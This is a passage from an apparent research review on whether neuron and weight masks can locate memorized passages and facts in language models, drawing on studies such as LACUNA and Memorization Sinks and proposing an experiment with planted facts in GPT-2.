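| Activations | −29.5 / −4.7 | −25.5 / −6.1 | −26.8 / −8.1 |
| Random choice | −0.5 / −0.5 | −0.3 / −0.3 | −0.2 / −0.2 |

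The masks erase the target passage most effectively, but they also damage other passages more than integrated gradients does, partly because their suppression is stronger. In Pythia 6.9B, Hard Concrete lowers accuracy on the target by 29.2 points with 0.1% of the neurons, about as much as integrated gradients does with 0.5%. With these settings, Hard Concrete lowers accuracy on other passages by 3.8 points, compared with 4.9 for integrated gradients. The same comparison slightly favours the mask in GPT-2 XL, but integrated gradients is clearly more selective in Pythia 2.8B.

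Neither mask is trained with a loss that protects other passages, so DEL does not show how selective a mask trained with one could be. Training a mask for one passage took about a minute on Pythia 6.9B, while integrated gradients took 43 minutes, so adding control passages to the search seems practical.

The damage is greatest among related passages. Removing the neurons for one postal address makes the model worse at others, and the same happens among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. A small group of neurons affects both the order of the zodiac signs and the order of the planets. Chang and colleagues leave open whether the search fails to separate these texts or the model really uses the same neurons for them. INJ can't distinguish these explanations because each altered model contains only one planted sentence. Planting two related sentences in separate neurons of the same model would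 do so, since any confusion between them would then come largely from the search.

Chang and colleagues also compared removing neurons from many layers with removing the same number from one layer. For the three methods that don't train masks, removing neurons from many layers erased much more of the target, except when the single layer was one of the lowest, where removal damaged all passages. This result is consistent with memories extending over many layers, but it may also arise because taking all the neurons from one layer means including some with lower scores.

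### Planting personal details in single weights

LACUNA, which Boglioni and colleagues released in July 2026, is a closer match for weight masks that isolate facts, because it assigns details about invented people to individual weights instead of neurons. Its models learn each detail from several kinds of text, including articles, forum posts and questions with answers.

The researchers divided 1,200 people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5% of the eligible weights, with no overlap between groups. When training the model on text about a person, they computed the gradient for all the weights but applied it only to the weights assigned to that person's group. They mixed ordinary text into the same training and let it update every weight. The model was meant to forget the people in three of the groups and remember the rest, so the correct target was the 15% of eligible weights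 assigned to those three groups.

This design reduces the risk that the planted weights look different from the rest. A classifier trained to recognise them scored 0.485, compared with 0.438 for guessing.

They then asked whether existing unlearning methods change the weights that hold the details. They scored each weight by, for example, how much it changed or whether that change reversed the effect of training. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen target weight scores higher than a randomly chosen other weight, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For each method, they report the result from the type of score that worked best. The last column below shows the share of email-address tokens that the 1-billion-parameter model still predicts correctly.

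| Method | Where it makes changes | AUC, 1B model | AUC, 7B model | Email tokens still right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | Feed-forward output matrices in five layers | 0.500 | 0.500 | 63.2% |
| MemFlex | Modules selected by comparing gradients | 0.500 to 0.501 | 0.500 | 36.8% |
| SimNPO | No selection of modules or weights | 0.515 to 0.516 | 0.512 to 0.516 | 17.7% |
| OracleGrad | Only the correct weights, which it receives in advance | 0.913 to 0.915 | 0.910 to 0.911 | 1.6% |

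None of these methods learns a mask. The researchers also did not run causal tracing on their models. They chose the layers for AlphaEdit, which builds on ROME, based on earlier findings.

AlphaEdit and MemFlex were almost certain to score near 0.5 because the target weights are scattered at random. About 15% of the weights in every large matrix are targets, so no matrix is a better choice than another. The methods could score well only by changing the target weights more strongly than the others within a matrix. Boglioni and colleagues also checked for this and found no improvement. LACUNA therefore shows that the methods do not single out individual weights, but it can't test whether they would find the right layer or module if the targets were concentrated in one.

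A weight mask would be a more natural candidate because it has a separate entry for each weight. But it is harder to find than the neuron masks of Chang and colleagues, because it has more than a thousand times as many entries in GPT-2 small.

The most important result for masks may be that a model can stop giving an answer even when the changes barely favour the weights that store it. In the smaller model, MemFlex and SimNPO reduced the share of correct tokens in driver's licence numbers to below 1%. Suppressing a fact is therefore very weak evidence of where it is stored. Targeting mattered more for side effects. In the 7B model, SimNPO lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 25 to 31 points, while OracleGrad lowered them by at most 1.5. The two methods also use different training objectives, so location may not explain the whole difference.

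According to Boglioni and colleagues, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed that successful unlearning does not depend causally on changing the parameters that localization methods select. Hase and colleagues found much the same for editing. Both findings are compatible with the OracleGrad result, because OracleGrad is given the true location instead of an estimate. If localization methods usually select the wrong weights, there is little reason to expect their selections to help.

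### Separating memories during training

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, examined whether ordinary training keeps memorized text separate enough to remove cleanly. They trained a model about the size of GPT-2 medium on simple children's stories and repeated 100 of them 128 times. In a second data set, the repeated stories also contained random strings of tokens. They then used Hard Concrete and integrated gradients, as implemented in Chang and colleagues' code, to find neurons. They removed these neurons and measured the loss on the repeated stories and new ones.

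Both methods made the model worse at the repeated stories, but also worse at new ones. Hard Concrete did poorly on both data sets. Integrated gradients removed the random strings well with little other damage, but was much less effective on natural stories. This is a reason for caution about the DEL scores, since a method that does well on an unusual string may do badly on text that resembles the rest of what the model has learned.

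Ghosal and colleagues attribute the difficulty to entanglement, in which the model memorizes a story by adjusting the same features it uses for other text. They prove a version of this for a network with two linear layers. Under their assumptions, training ends at the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Suppose memorizing a text requires a total change of 2. Putting all of it in one new direction adds 4 to the sum. Spreading it evenly over ten directions, nine of them already in use, adds at most about 0.6, so training does not end at the solution that uses only the new direction. The proof assumes both solutions fit the data perfectly, which may not hold for a particular fact in a transformer.

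Deciding in advance which neurons may learn the repeated stories did not solve the problem. The researchers let those stories update only one group of neurons and all other text update only the rest. The model learned less well, and the longer it trained, the more removing the first group harmed the model's predictions on new stories. The neurons had adapted to one another. For example, if a neuron in the first group adds 0.3 to some output on ordinary text, the other neurons can learn to subtract 0.3, so removing that neuron leaves the output 0.3 too low.

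Their own method therefore keeps most memory neurons switched off during training. All text uses 70% of the feed-forward neurons. The other 30% form a pool, and each text activates its own fixed selection of about a third of it. The shared neurons rarely operate alongside the same combination of memory neurons, so they have less chance to become dependent on it. After training, the researchers remove the whole pool.

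The resulting model did about as well on new stories as a normally trained one. Its loss on the repeated stories rose to about two thirds of that of a model that had not memorized them, compared with almost zero after normal training. This was a better trade-off than either Hard Concrete or integrated gradients achieved, but the comparison is not between three ways of finding the same location. The pool exists only because of the special training, so the method cannot be applied to a finished model. Ghosal and colleagues also did not test whether a learned mask could find the right neurons in the pool, although their design would allow it.

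### From planted text to ordinary facts

The INJ results show that a learned mask can find a small storage place when there is one, and that it does so better than attribution. This supports using masks as a tool, but it does not show that GPT-2 stores "A chart is a map" in such a place. Chang and colleagues created the small storage place by freezing all the other weights, whereas in pretraining every weight could change each time the model read about charts or maps.

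LACUNA provides some evidence that models do not naturally confine what they learn. Models allowed to use all their weights memorized more personal details than those restricted to 5% per group. Models restricted to 1% or 2% did not memorize the details well enough to be useful. Preliminary trials showed no clear difference between using scattered weights for the 5% and using whole neurons and attention heads. Training can apparently force a model to store the same details in any of many different places, so there may be no particular place where a fact must be stored.

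A fact also constrains the search less than a memorized passage does. Chang and colleagues distinguish facts from memorized passages because people can express a fact in many ways, while a memorized passage has a fixed form. The search had to preserve 48 predicted tokens for each Pythia passage, but the GPT-2 experiments use only one prediction per fact, so many more masks may fit the data equally well.

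The GPT-2 masks also overlap in a way one would not expect from planted material. Chang and colleagues chose new random neurons for each sentence, so correct selections for different sentences would share almost no neurons. But the masks for different WordNet facts shared about as many weights as masks for the same facts did. Redundant storage could explain why masks for the same facts differ, but not why masks for different facts overlap about as much.

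### Planting relational facts for a weight mask

None of these three studies tests a weight mask on relational facts stored in a known location. A researcher could run such a test in GPT-2 small by inventing facts such as "A trosk is a kind of lamp" and randomly choosing 1% of the maskable weights, about 425,000, to store them. As in LACUNA, text about the invented facts would update only these weights, while ordinary text would update all of them. The share would have to be larger if the model couldn't learn the facts with 1%. The mask search of Bayazit and colleagues could then run unchanged, with its usual control facts. A random mask of 425,000 weights would contain about 4,250 of the chosen ones, so even moderate success would be easy to detect.

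The same experiment could test whether suppression depends on removing the weights that store the facts. The researchers would plant the facts in the lower half of the model and let the mask remove weights only from the upper half. If the mask still suppressed the planted facts and spared the controls, its success could not show where the model stored the facts.

One could also train another copy of GPT-2 on the same facts with all its weights free to change, then run the search from several random starts on both copies. If the masks agreed closely in the copy whose facts were planted in a known place but not in the other, the disagreement would come from the way unrestricted training spreads facts through the model. If the masks disagreed in both copies, the search would be unreliable, and the low overlap between the original GPT-2 masks would be weak evidence about how the model stores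 facts.
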